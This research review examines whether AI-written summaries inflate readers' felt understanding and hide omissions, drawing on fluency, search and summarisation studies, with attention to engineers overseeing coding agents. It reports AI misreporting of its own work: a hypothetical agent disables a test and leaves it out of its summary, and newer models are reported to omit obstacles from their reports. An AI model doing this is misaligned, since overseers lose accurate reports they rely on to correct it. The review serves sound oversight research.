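The engineer read in the summary that the agent had made a slow query faster. She knows what the change achieved, but she may not know why the query was slow or what else in the billing system depends on it. An agent's record is a series of steps, so it is more like a procedure or a plot than a device such as a zip. If Rozenblit and Keil's results carry over, overseers will overrate their understanding of the altered software more than their knowledge of what the agent did to it.

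Looking something up seems to produce a similar illusion. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) report nine experiments in which people mistook access to information for their own understanding. After searching the internet for explanations, participants rated themselves as better able to answer questions on unrelated topics, even when the search had turned up nothing useful. The effect remained when the comparison group spent as long on the same content, and it did not arise because participants thought the question was about what they could look up.

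Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations online rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Because both groups read the same text, the difference must come from something about searching, not from the ease of the text. An overseer who receives a finished summary resembles the people who only read, while one who questions a model herself is more like the searchers and may be more prone to mistake the model's knowledge for her own. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) extends the idea to AI in this way, but as a conjecture that experiments with chatbots have only begun to test.

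### The case against fluency effects

In *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, Michael Serra of Texas Tech University accepts that ease of reading misleads people in the laboratory but doubts that it matters much elsewhere. In a typical experiment, people study some words in clear type and others that are blurred, upside down or in alternating capitals, and predict how well they will remember each one. They generally expect to remember the clear words better, even when they remember both equally well. Serra points out that textbooks are rarely printed this way. The effects are often small even with such extreme materials.

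These effects also depend on conditions that ordinary reading seldom meets. People have to see both clear and unclear material, the contrast has to be obvious, and they probably also need to be short of time. Yue, Castel and Bjork (2013), in *When disfluency is—and is not—a desirable difficulty*, showed people lists of blurred and clear words in five experiments. Serra cites their work as evidence that the effect disappears when people see only one kind of type or have long enough to study. Magreehan, Serra and colleagues (2016), in *Further boundary conditions for the effects of perceptual disfluency*, found an effect only when each participant saw both kinds of type and nothing else distinguished easy items from hard ones. When some word pairs were related, such as "flame" and "fire", people relied on that and ignored the type. A student reading a poor photocopy at home has plenty of time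 and many better cues, so the print quality is unlikely to affect her judgement of the article.

Attempts to make readers more careful by using hard-to-read type have produced equally fragile results. Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan (2011) found that students learned more from material in a less readable typeface, and one later study replicated the result, but others did not. Yue and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which unclear type had no effect on memory or made it worse. Alter and others (2007) reported that unclear type helped people resist tempting wrong answers to puzzles, but according to Reber and Greifeneder, later attempts reproduced that result only in selected groups or not at all. These findings give little reason to expect overseers to catch more errors if their summaries are set in hard-to-read type.

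The objection is convincing about typefaces, but AI summaries are easy to read mainly because of their wording and organisation. Reber and Greifeneder separate perceptual fluency, which comes from how a text looks or sounds, from conceptual fluency, which comes from how well its ideas fit together and fit what the reader knows. Serra makes a similar distinction, describing experiments by Shana Carpenter and colleagues in which students watched a short lesson from either a confident, well-organised lecturer or a nervous and apparently disorganised one. Students thought they had learned more from the confident lecturer, but the two groups did equally well on the test. Serra says this might be a real problem for students, and thinks it makes worries about typefaces look even less important.

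The lecturer experiments are probably better evidence about AI summaries than any of the experiments with blurred words, because language models write as confidently and neatly as the first lecturer spoke, and because the experimenters measured the students' learning as well as their confidence. However, the students were listening to a person, so they may have been judging the lecturer's competence as well as their own learning.

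Serra's point about contrast also applies to some of the research on simplified science. Participants in the 2017 and 2021 experiments read both easy and difficult texts, so a difficult one may have made the next easy one feel easier. The Cologne viewers, who saw only one kind of video, still became more confident, but the effect was much smaller, with a partial eta squared of 0.028 compared with 0.149 for the similar rating in 2021. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to contrast. Still, the smaller effect is the safer guide for an overseer who reads only AI summaries, because they have no difficult version to compare them with.

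### An introductory text on natural selection

*Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (Withall, Mensink and Rapp, 2025) provides the best evidence that easy text need not mislead, because it tested what readers knew. One group read a 1,141-word introduction to natural selection adapted from a biology textbook, and a comparison group read an equally long text about comets. In the second of three experiments, 452 American adults rated their knowledge of natural selection before and after reading. They then answered 24 questions that applied the theory to anteaters, whales, cacti and mosquitoes, so memorising sentences from the text would not have been enough.

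On a 100-point scale, confidence rose by 11.9 points among people who read about natural selection and by 1.1 among those who read about comets. The natural selection group averaged 12.0 correct answers and the comet group 10.0, a difference of about 8 percentage points. Confidence and knowledge therefore rose by similar amounts. Bias was 16.6 points after the natural selection text and 13.7 after the comet text. This difference is not significant, but the data are consistent with a real one of up to about 8 points.

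So readers of the introduction were overconfident, but hardly more than people who had read about comets. Most of the overconfidence was there before anyone read anything. In the third experiment, where everyone also took the test at the start, bias before reading was already 15.3 points in people who then learned their score on that first test and 18.4 in people who did not. It fell to 3.8 in the first group but only to 17.5 in the second.

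The size of these biases is less reliable than the comparison between groups. Withall and colleagues calculated bias by averaging five ratings, including one of how much participants knew relative to others, and subtracting the percentage of correct answers. None of the ratings asked people to predict their score, and somebody who rates her knowledge at 65 does not necessarily expect to get 65 per cent of a difficult test right. But both groups answered the same questions, so this problem can't explain why reading the introduction added so little to the bias.

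This result doesn't fit well with a simple rule that easy text makes people overconfident. It is compatible with the experiments on simplified science, though, because those measured something different. A reader can judge fairly accurately how much she has learned about natural selection and still be too ready to decide, without an expert, whether a particular claim about it is true. The text also made accurate self-assessment easier. Withall and colleagues describe it as carefully designed to give a basic understanding, without distracting material or anything that might encourage misplaced confidence, and the test covered the subject the text was meant to teach.

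### How far the findings reach AI summaries

The easiness effect is well supported by studies in medicine, climate science, technology, psychology and educational research, using both invented and published texts. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* also cites a 2024 study by Mohajerzad and colleagues that found the effect in professional practitioners, who were less inclined to rely on expertise after reading an easy text. Working in a field may therefore not protect overseers from it. The evidence that simplified texts are more believable is weaker. In some studies, readers found texts more credible when they included references and details of methods. Jonas and colleagues (2023) compared these features directly with simpler language and found that only the features increased credibility.

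The last step, in which a reader who feels she has understood stops looking, has less evidence than the others. The experiments on simplified science recorded what people said they wanted or intended, but none gave participants the full source and counted how many opened it. In the two studies that asked about interest in the full paper, plain summaries left that interest unchanged or increased it.

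Applying these findings to AI prose is an extrapolation. People wrote or adapted the texts in the experiments, and most of the readers were laypeople or students with nothing at stake. An overseer has more reason to be careful. But she usually hopes the agent has succeeded, which may make her more susceptible, because the effect appeared in the 2021 experiment only when readers already agreed with the claim.

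AI summaries also differ from most of these texts in what makes them easy to read. The easy versions in the 2012 and 2021 experiments replaced the technical terms but kept the whole argument. The engineer's summary was easy partly because it was short, and the language model had made it short by leaving out most of the record.

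## What AI summaries leave out or change, and whether readers notice

A language model's summary leaves out most of the source and may change some of what it keeps. A reader who has the source can check any claim in the summary against it, but she can't look up facts the summary omits. People who have only part of the facts also tend to feel that they have enough.

### Invented claims, overgeneralised claims and omissions

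An invented claim has no basis in the source. An overgeneralised claim has some basis but covers more than the source supports. An omission leaves out something the reader needed. The engineer's summary had only an omission, but a worse summary could have had all three.

| Error | In the agent's record | On the page | How the engineer could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | The agent never contacted the database team | "The database team approved the new time limit" | Search the record for the approval |
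| Overgeneralised claim | Every test that ran passed | "Every test passes" | Compare the sentence with the test results |
| Omission | The agent switched off a test at step 212 | Nothing | Read the record, or think of asking about disabled tests |

If the page makes fifteen claims, the engineer can look up each one, but to find an omission she has to read the whole record or guess what might be missing. The only hint in her summary was the phrase "that ran", which she would have questioned only if she was already suspicious.

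An omission is an error only if it matters to the reader. *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a study of AI assistants that store information about their users, cites a criterion from Kim and others, who count a fact as critical if removing it changes the decision of a model that reads the text. The disabled test would probably be critical by this criterion, but the engineer could not have applied it herself without the missing fact.

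### Claims the cited pages do not support

Google's AI Overviews are AI summaries that appear above the ordinary search results and cite web pages. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0 per cent of the claims. The average overview made about 13 claims, of which between one and two were unsupported.

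For most of these claims, 7.0 per cent of all claims, the researchers found nothing on the point in any cited page. Some may be true, and some may have had support on YouTube or social media pages, which the researchers did not check. The cited pages contradicted another 2.7 per cent of claims and disagreed with one another about 1.4 per cent. One contradicted claim was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, whereas the cited pages describe a loop around it without entering orbit. The model's verdicts seem reliable. Two people rechecked 100 of them and agreed with 98, including all 60 verdicts that a claim was unsupported.

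Readers have to open the cited sources to spot the unsupported claims. The websites the overviews cited were more credible, on average, than the ordinary results on the same page, but their credibility had little to do with whether they supported the claims. A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that the overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent. This is some evidence that people stop looking after they read a summary, which the experiments on simplified science did not measure. However, many of those searchers may have wanted only a simple fact, such as the time of a match, and found it.

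The audit started from the claims on the page, so it could not detect what the overviews left out. It would have given the engineer's summary a perfect score. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) mentions an earlier audit that did look for omissions, in AI Overviews about pregnancy and baby care. The vast majority of those overviews left out basic medical safeguards.

### From "was effective" to "is effective"

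Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied to a whole category without any number or limit ("parental warmth is protective"), if it was in the present tense, or if it recommended an action. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives a typical example, in which "The treatment was effective in this study" becomes "The treatment is effective". A doctor could read the new sentence as applying to her own patient, though the original described only the patients in the study.

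Summaries by six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the originals to contain a broad conclusion. In a set of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained one. When the researchers simply asked ChatGPT-4o to summarise these abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one, compared with 80 when they also told it to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models, this instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. A reader who asks for accuracy may therefore put more trust in a less reliable summary.

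Summaries by LLaMA 3.3 70B contained broad conclusions about 70 percentage points more often than the originals did. For the Claude models, the difference ranged from −1 to 20 points and was not statistically significant. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent.

Peters and Chin-Yee also took expert summaries of 100 medical articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The expert summaries were not detectably broader than the articles, but the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of the same articles as in the expert ones. This comparison included only GPT models and DeepSeek, not the Claude models that had done best on the abstracts, so the gap may be smaller for an overseer who can choose her model.

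These figures measure changes of scope, which do not always make a claim false. The researchers judged summaries against the source's wording and did not ask whether the evidence justified a broader claim. For example, "aspirin reduces fever" is true, although it goes beyond the result of any single trial. But an overseer reads a summary to learn what the source supports, so broader wording misleads her even when it is true. She is unlikely to notice it, because a textbook would also use a phrase like "the treatment is effective" for a well-established finding.

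It is hard to say how far error rates have fallen since then. In this study the newer models, tested in March 2025, tended to overgeneralise more than the older ones. The audit of AI Overviews is more recent but measures a different error. Its 11 per cent is not directly comparable with the result of an earlier evaluation that Xu and colleagues cite, in which between 50 and 90 per cent of statements by models with web access lacked full support. The earlier evaluation covered other systems and counted only full support, while Xu and colleagues also accepted claims that the pages supported only in vaguer terms.

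### A collision missing from 19 of 20 summaries

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) counted the errors in AI summaries of two short animated videos. In both, a red car drives up to a junction and hits a pedestrian. The videos are nearly identical, except that one junction has a stop sign and the other a yield sign. The researchers gave each video to ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite five times and asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words (SmarterArticles, *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory*, 2026).

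Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6 per cent of the central details. Sixty per cent of the summaries also added things that were not in the video, such as extra vehicles. In one summary, the pedestrian never entered the road.

The models had plenty of room to mention the collision, since the videos last 25 seconds and the summaries ran to at least 300 words. They may have failed to detect it, in which case the result shows more about how models process video than about how they summarise a written record. The 20 summaries also describe essentially one event, so 95 per cent is not a general rate of missing the main point. Both companies have since released stronger models.

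Results were better, though still poor, for a more varied sample of 120 video clips. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) put 37.5 per cent of the AI summaries in the highest category and 28.3 per cent in the lowest, which was for summaries with missing or invented facts that drastically changed the meaning of the event.

### Feeling informed with half the facts

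Would a reader sense that a summary had left out something important? Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) tested a similar question without AI in *The illusion of information adequacy*. They asked 1,261 American adults to read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Each of the other participants read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one option.

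People who had read only one side rated the adequacy of their information as highly as people who had read both did, and felt just as competent to decide. They also did not report noticeably more unanswered questions. But the missing arguments greatly affected what people recommended. About 88 per cent of those who had read only the arguments for merging recommended it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had read all the arguments and about 23 per cent of those who had read only the arguments against.

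Having fewer facts made people slightly more confident in their recommendation, at 71 on a 100-point scale compared with 65. When some of them then read the arguments they had missed, their average confidence fell from 71 to 67, and about a third did not stick to their original recommendation. The one-sided article may have left people surer because it contained no conflicting arguments. The engineer's page was one-sided in the same way, since it left out the one failing test.

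The experiment differs from reading a summary in that participants had no reason to think their article was incomplete, whereas the engineer knows that 400 steps do not fit on a page. She may allow for the missing steps, but she doesn't know how much to allow because she can't tell from the page whether they are routine or would change her decision. The experiment's measure of adequacy is imperfect because it combined whether people had enough information with whether the information was relevant and trustworthy. The ratings from people with only half the arguments may partly reflect how good they thought the article was.

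### When readers have already seen the source

An overseer who has read or watched the source should be better able to notice errors in a summary. In *Intelligent Semantic Matching (ISM) for Video Tutorial Search using Transformer Models* (2026), people watched or skimmed short videos and rated GPT-4's summaries of them. The ratings averaged 3.39 out of 4 for accuracy and 3.08 for completeness. Of 69 written comments, 22 complained of missing points or too little detail or explanation. So some readers notice gaps when the source is fresh in their minds, but the study did not count the gaps that nobody mentioned.

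In the second half of Sim and colleagues' study, participants watched one of the two videos. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and took a test of 12 questions, each with two possible answers. Some participants read a summary that the researchers had edited to name the wrong road sign. According to SmarterArticles, 331 people completed both sessions, and the analysis included 328.

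Of the participants who read an accurate summary, 83.6 per cent correctly remembered which sign they had seen, compared with 44.8 per cent of those who read the misleading one, a rate no better than guessing. Participants still remembered the video in general, as 96.6 per cent knew whether it took place by day or by night. The results did not depend on whether the researchers presented the summary as the work of an AI or of a person, and Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) adds that people's trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either.

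Psychologists have known since the 1970s that information people receive after an event can change their memory of it, which they call the misinformation effect. In 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a car accident and later gave some of them false details, including the same swap of a stop sign for a yield sign. Those people did worse on a memory test, especially if they received the false detail just before it. On this account, a reader who has seen the video is protected only if she remembers the sign clearly enough to notice the mismatch. Otherwise, she may later remember the summary's sign as part of the video. The participants in 2026 took their test soon after reading the summary, when its version was fresh, and at least a day after watching the video.

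The 39-point gap probably overstates the harm, because an accurate summary may have reminded people of the right sign. A group that read no summary would have shown how much of the gap came from accurate summaries helping and how much from inaccurate ones misleading. The experiment also changed a detail rather than omitting one. Someone who had watched a car hit a pedestrian might well notice if a summary left out the collision.

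Unlike these participants, an overseer can reopen the source, but she will do so only if something prompts her, and a false memory feels like an ordinary one. If she skimmed the agent's record on Monday and read in a summary on Wednesday that every test had passed, she might remember seeing them all pass.

However, misleading summaries do not always leave people more certain. In an experiment that PsyPost describes, participants read a news article and then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with an AI. Some of the summaries and discussions were honest and others included false details, with 36 people in each condition. According to Deccan Herald, people who received false details remembered less of the true information and were less confident about what they did remember. Unlike an omission, a false detail can conflict with what a reader already knows and make her doubt it.

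### What specialists could and could not detect

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each summarized the research on one clinical question, such as how to treat cluster headache. They had an average of 22 years of medical experience. Three AI systems answered the same questions using abstracts from the medical database PubMed. Each specialist then judged all four summaries for five questions that other specialists had answered, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated usefulness directly, but started every other score at ten and took off a point for each flaw they found.

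| Writer | Correctness | Completeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 9.14 | 8.86 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 6.12 |

The specialists identified the human summary 32 times out of 50, compared with the 12 or 13 expected from guessing. In half of their mistakes, they mistook Sonnet's summary for a colleague's. None of the differences between Sonnet and the specialists was statistically significant, though the difference in usefulness came close. These summaries date from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

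The scores reflect only the flaws the specialists found. The researchers did not plant any errors, so a 9.12 for correctness could mean that Sonnet made few mistakes or that its mistakes were hard to see. Recognising a colleague's writing is also a different skill from finding errors. Specialists often relied on style, focus or the choice of references, and a few relied on typing mistakes, which they took as a sign of a human author.

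The specialists did notice omissions. Their comments mention missing doses, important trials and warnings about who should not take a drug. One specialist correctly identified the human summary but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges. They could notice omissions because they already knew what a good answer should contain and had four answers side by side, so one could reveal a gap in another. They also spent more than 120 hours on 200 assessments, or over half an hour on each short summary.

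An engineer reading a summary of an agent's work has less information to check it against. She may know enough about databases to expect a report on a repair to cover testing, much as a specialist expects a report on a drug to give the dose. But she can't work out from general knowledge what the agent did at step 212 of a particular run. She also usually has only one summary, so she can't compare it with another account.

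### Agents' reports on their own work

Agents often report on their own work, so overseers depend on them to mention what went wrong. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) compares two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The results were similar on most of the company's alignment tests, and the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, the new models were more likely to omit from their reports an obstacle that had stopped them from doing the work, such as a missing file.

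An overseer who saw only the reports could mistake both changes for progress. She would read about fewer improper actions because there were fewer, and about fewer obstacles because the models had stopped mentioning some of them. A summary of many such reports would also leave out those obstacles.

Instructions can reduce this problem or make it worse. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, made the omissions much less common, so the models can often report an obstacle when instructed to. *Remembered as Brief* reports that when an assistant has stored a belief about what its user prefers or can handle, it may silently drop facts that matter to a decision, even in answer to unrelated questions. An overseer who once asked for short answers about her travel plans might later receive a short report on a billing repair, with no note that anything was left out.

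An overseer can also require every report to contain a line such as "Tests switched off". An agent that has disabled a test must then either admit it or write "none", a false claim that the overseer could check with a single search of the record. But the line helps only if whoever designed the report thought of disabled tests.

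## What experiments with AI summaries find about felt and real understanding

Only a few experiments have measured both how much people understood after using AI summaries and how much they thought they understood, and the results differ. People who read only a summary usually know less about the source than people who read the source itself. In the largest set of experiments, summary readers also said they had learned less, so they were not clearly overconfident. In two smaller studies, people were more confident than their explanations or answers justified. In one of these, though, rereading the original had nearly the same effect as using an AI study guide.

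### What summary readers know about the source

Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, gave 195 Americans aged 18 to 22 five passages from the reading section of the ACT, a university admissions test. Each participant read one passage in its original form and used a different GPT-4-based tool for each of the other four. One tool replaced the passage with a summary. The other three kept the full text and added an outline, a chatbot that answered questions, or one that asked them. Participants then answered the ACT's ten questions on the original passage without being able to look back at it, which is a fair test of whether a summary reader understands the source.

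Based on the published group averages, readers scored about 69 per cent after the original passage and 62 per cent after the summary. They averaged between 68 and 72 per cent with the three tools that kept the full text. The lower scores after the summary therefore seem to come from not having the original, rather than from using AI.

Etkin and colleagues instead emphasise a difference between better and weaker readers. They divided participants by their score on the original passage and found that the summary lowered the better readers' scores from 82.5 to 66.5 per cent but raised the weaker readers' scores from 44.9 to 55.4. Much of this contrast is probably due to chance, through regression to the mean. Someone who guesses luckily on ten questions lands in the better group and will tend to do worse on the next passage, whatever she reads. This would also explain why the better group's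 scores fell and the weaker group's rose with all four tools.

A second comparison largely avoids this problem because it divides participants by their results on university admissions tests taken up to five years earlier. People with high results scored 76.5 per cent after the original and 67.6 after the summary. People with low results scored 66.2 and 61.5, and those who had never taken an admissions test scored 62.1 and 56.8, but neither drop was statistically significant. So skilled readers got about one more question in ten wrong after the summary, and there is little sign that it helped anyone else. An experienced engineer is probably more like the skilled readers.

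Participants rated each tool's effectiveness and how much they enjoyed it, but they did not rate their own understanding. The better and weaker readers gave similar ratings, so the better readers may not have noticed that the summary was lowering their scores. However, a rating of a tool is a poor substitute for a predicted score.

An older experiment suggests one way such losses can arise. In *Increasing Women's Knowledge about HPV Using BERT Text Summarization*, women recruited online read either an article about HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, or a version that a language model had cut to 17 per cent of its length. Those who read the full article correctly answered more of the general questions about the virus. In particular, they were more likely to know that HPV has many types and that it usually needs no treatment, which a woman who has just tested positive would want to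 know. The researchers suggest that the short version may not have covered these two points clearly.

Summaries may also affect how much work readers do on a text. *Generative AI summarization tools and deep reading comprehension among Chinese university students* surveyed 608 undergraduates and found that those who used summarisation tools more had lower comprehension scores. They also reported connecting ideas, restating them and finding examples less often, which statistically accounted for almost all of the difference in scores. Among highly motivated students, using the tools more was not associated with doing less of this work. But a survey can't show whether the tool use or the weaker comprehension came first, and students who struggle with long texts have more reason to ask for summaries.

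### When the original is too hard to follow

A summary helps more when the reader could not have understood the original. *From complexity to clarity* compared simple texts written by a GPT model with complex texts from the scientific journal *PNAS*. People who read the simple texts understood the science better and summarised it more accurately in their own words, according to language models that rated their answers. Simple summaries might also help a non-specialist overseeing an agent's chemistry work to understand at least the main points.

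*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied summaries adapted to the individual reader. Fifty people without medical training first read plain-language summaries of three reviews of medical evidence, written by experts. For each of three more reviews, they asked a chatbot at least three questions about the scientific abstract, and the chatbot then used the conversation to write a summary for them. Participants understood the reviews better with the personalised summaries and rated those summaries more highly.

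The improvement may not be due entirely to the personalised summaries, because participants had also discussed the abstract with a chatbot before reading them. Practice could also have helped, since the personalised summaries always came second. Chan and colleagues chose this order because talking to a chatbot might teach people skills that would improve their later reading. Scores jumped at the switch between conditions rather than climbing steadily, which makes practice a less likely explanation. The results include only the 50 people who stayed to the end, out of the 83 who completed the first stage.

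The comprehension questions covered each review's purpose and results but not details of its methods. Those questions are reasonable for patients, but they don't test whether participants could judge the quality of the evidence, which is closer to an overseer's job. Participants rated the summaries but didn't predict their own scores, so the study can't show whether they were overconfident.

Chan and colleagues also tested several ways of personalising summaries and found that these could increase the risk of invented claims and of reinforcing what the reader already believed. Readers would have trouble noticing either problem. Participants rated how faithful each summary seemed to the abstract, but the researchers had to check actual faithfulness separately. An engineer who asks mostly about the speed of the billing job might get an excellent summary about speed and be even less likely to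 learn about the disabled test.

How much readers like a summary can be a poor guide to how much they learn from it. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and others in which readers rated AI-written and human-written summaries similarly but understood the human-written ones better. The readers apparently did not notice the difference. However, they were rating the text, and a reader can think a text is well written while doubting that she understood it.

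### People who learned less and said so

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, comparing people who learned from AI summaries with people who learned from web links. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) describes their theory that people who get a summary develop shallower knowledge than people who use links, "even when the core facts in the results are the same", because they don't have to find and combine the information themselves.

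*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experiments. In the first, 1,104 people learned about planting a vegetable garden from either ChatGPT or a Google search, then wrote advice for an imagined friend. ChatGPT and Google might have supplied different facts, so in the second experiment all 1,979 participants received the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The third experiment compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overviews, which ruled out differences between the two companies' products.

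People who used the AI summaries spent less time learning and writing. Their advice was shorter and more alike, and they felt less ownership of it. They also reported learning fewer new things, so if their knowledge was shallower, they seem to have been at least partly aware of it.

This result counts against the idea that AI summaries make people overconfident, but does not refute it. Suppose link readers know 7 things out of 10 and think they know 8, while summary readers know 5 and think they know 7. The summary readers would report less knowledge but overestimate it by two points rather than one. To detect this, the researchers would have needed to measure what people knew and what they thought they knew on the same scale. They inferred knowledge from the advice people wrote, but someone who knows plenty and makes little effort can also write short advice. Hedrih notes that participants'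 pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, though the results held in later experiments on topics that mattered to participants.

Fisher and colleagues found that searching the internet inflates people's confidence, so the link readers may also have overestimated how much they learned. This could partly explain why they reported learning more.

Participants may have judged their learning by how much work they had done. Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, writes that getting a polished answer from a chatbot "feels like effortless learning". Spending twenty minutes on gardening websites gives someone an obvious reason to think she has learned something, which reading one short answer does not. In these experiments more effort came with more knowledge, so effort was a useful cue. It would be less useful to an engineer who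 spends twenty minutes studying a one-page summary, because further study won't reveal what the page leaves out.

According to Hedrih, the difference appeared even when the summaries came with real-time web links. A link from a summary to the agent's full record may therefore not be enough to give an engineer the knowledge she would get by working through the record. But she has more at stake than people giving hypothetical advice about vegetables, so she has more reason to follow the link.

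### The same explanation from a chatbot

*Overconfidence without Understanding* reports contrary evidence from an experiment with 102 university students. The students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions. Before predicting, one group asked a customised version of ChatGPT for explanations and received answers the researchers had prepared. A second group received the same texts without a chatbot, and a third received nothing. Everyone then wrote explanations and rated them.

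The students who had used the chatbot rated their own explanations furthest below what they had predicted. Their explanations were also less accurate than those of students who had read the same texts directly, based on human scoring and measures such as length and variety of vocabulary. They had overestimated how well they could explain the answers and realized this only when they tried.

Both groups received the same texts, so neither the ease of the wording nor missing information can explain the difference between them. Getting the text by asking a chatbot must have mattered in some way. The students who did so may have read less carefully, which would account for their worse explanations. Or they may have mistaken the chatbot's ability to answer for their own, as Fisher and colleagues suggest people do with search engines. That would account for their high predictions but not, on its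 own, for their worse explanations.

The evidence is suggestive but not strong. If the groups were of similar size, each had only about 34 students. The gap that the researchers call an illusion is the drop from the students' predictions to their own later ratings, which could be large because the predictions were too high or because the later ratings were too harsh. Given the scorers' judgments, harshness is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but those judgments don't show how many points too high the predictions were.

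The two sets of experiments also asked different questions. Melumad and Yun's participants rated how much they had learned, while these students rated how well they could explain the subject. A person might admit that she learned little from a chatbot and still expect to explain the subject well. Melumad and Yun also compared AI users with people who had to search for information, whereas the students without a chatbot were given a text. The result therefore applies more to an engineer who questions the model herself than to one who only reads a finished summary.

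Studies of students using ChatGPT have also found that feelings and results can diverge. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes one in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement with their work but did worse on tests than students who used traditional methods. People may take feeling engaged as a sign that they understand, though it is different from feeling that they have understood.

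### AI study guides and predicted scores

The best measure of overconfidence comes from a master's thesis, *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026). In it, 273 students at the University of Maryland read six texts of about 900 words, adapted from those Griffin and colleagues had used, with five minutes for each. After each text, they rated how well they had understood it and predicted the percentage of questions they would get right on a later test.

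The students then had another five minutes with each text. One group reread it. A second group had the text on screen beside a study guide written by ChatGPT. The third group had the same layout, but the guide had 20 blanks, each with a choice of four words. Everyone then repeated the two judgements and took a test of 13 multiple-choice questions on each text. Eight questions were about details in the text and five required inferences from it.

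The guides did not improve scores. There was no clear difference between the three groups on the whole test, on the detail questions or on the inference questions. However, their confidence did differ. These are the average biases that Klopukh estimated, in percentage points:

| Second session | Bias after first reading | Bias after second session |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the text | +5 | +11 |
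| Text with a plain guide | +8 | +15 |
| Text with a fill-in guide | +6 | +6 |

The students took the test only once, so any change in bias must come from a change in their predictions. Students who reread the text or used a plain guide raised their predicted scores by about 6 or 7 points, while those who filled in blanks did not raise theirs. The thesis's abstract describes this as a reduction in overconfidence, but the fill-in guide only kept overconfidence from rising.

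The comparison between the plain guide and rereading matters most for AI summaries. After adjusting for their earlier bias, students who used the plain guide were only about 2 points more overconfident than those who reread, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the added overconfidence therefore came from going over the material again, with or without AI. An engineer who reads her summary twice may become more confident the second time for the same reason.

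Filling in blanks probably helped because a student who can't choose the right word has reason to doubt that she knows the text. Glenberg and Epstein's participants likewise judged their own understanding more accurately after trying a question. But on average, Klopukh's students did not finish all 20 blanks in five minutes. Running out of time may have lowered their general confidence without showing them which texts they had misunderstood.

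Relative accuracy helps to separate these explanations. Klopukh measured it with Kendall's tau-a, which resembles gamma but divides by the number of all pairs of texts, including ties:

tau-a = (C − D) / (number of pairs)

The fill-in guide seems to have restrained students' overall confidence more than it helped them identify the texts they knew badly. Their relative accuracy (tau-a) hardly changed in the second session, though it should have risen if filling in the blanks had helped with this. They finished about 0.12 higher than the rereaders, but partly because the rereaders had become worse at telling which texts they knew well.

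The students judged the guides fairly accurately. They enjoyed the guides more than rereading, but there was little evidence that they thought the guides helped them understand more, which was consistent with their scores. Students who trusted AI more did not show more overconfidence. So people can like an AI summary and trust the AI that wrote it without overrating what they learned.

Klopukh's students had already read the originals and could see them beside the guides. An overseer usually has neither advantage. Klopukh had removed the answers to half of the detail questions from the guides, yet students who used the guides did about as well on those questions as the rereaders. They could still find the missing details in the originals, whereas the engineer would have had to open the record.

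### How much a summary sways its readers

People may also fail to notice how much of their opinion comes from a summary. In *First Impressions*, participants were wary of AI summaries but often swayed by them. The 278 participants rated four products on five-point scales before and after reading an AI summary, and again before and after reading user reviews. On average, the AI summary shifted their attitude to a product by about two-thirds of a point in the summary's direction.

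Participants also ranked the sources by how helpful they had been. In about two-thirds of cases, they gave the higher rank to the source that had influenced them more. In about 28 per cent, they ranked the reviews higher even though the AI summary had influenced them more, and in about 5 per cent they did the reverse. So when participants misjudged the influence of an AI summary, they usually underrated it.

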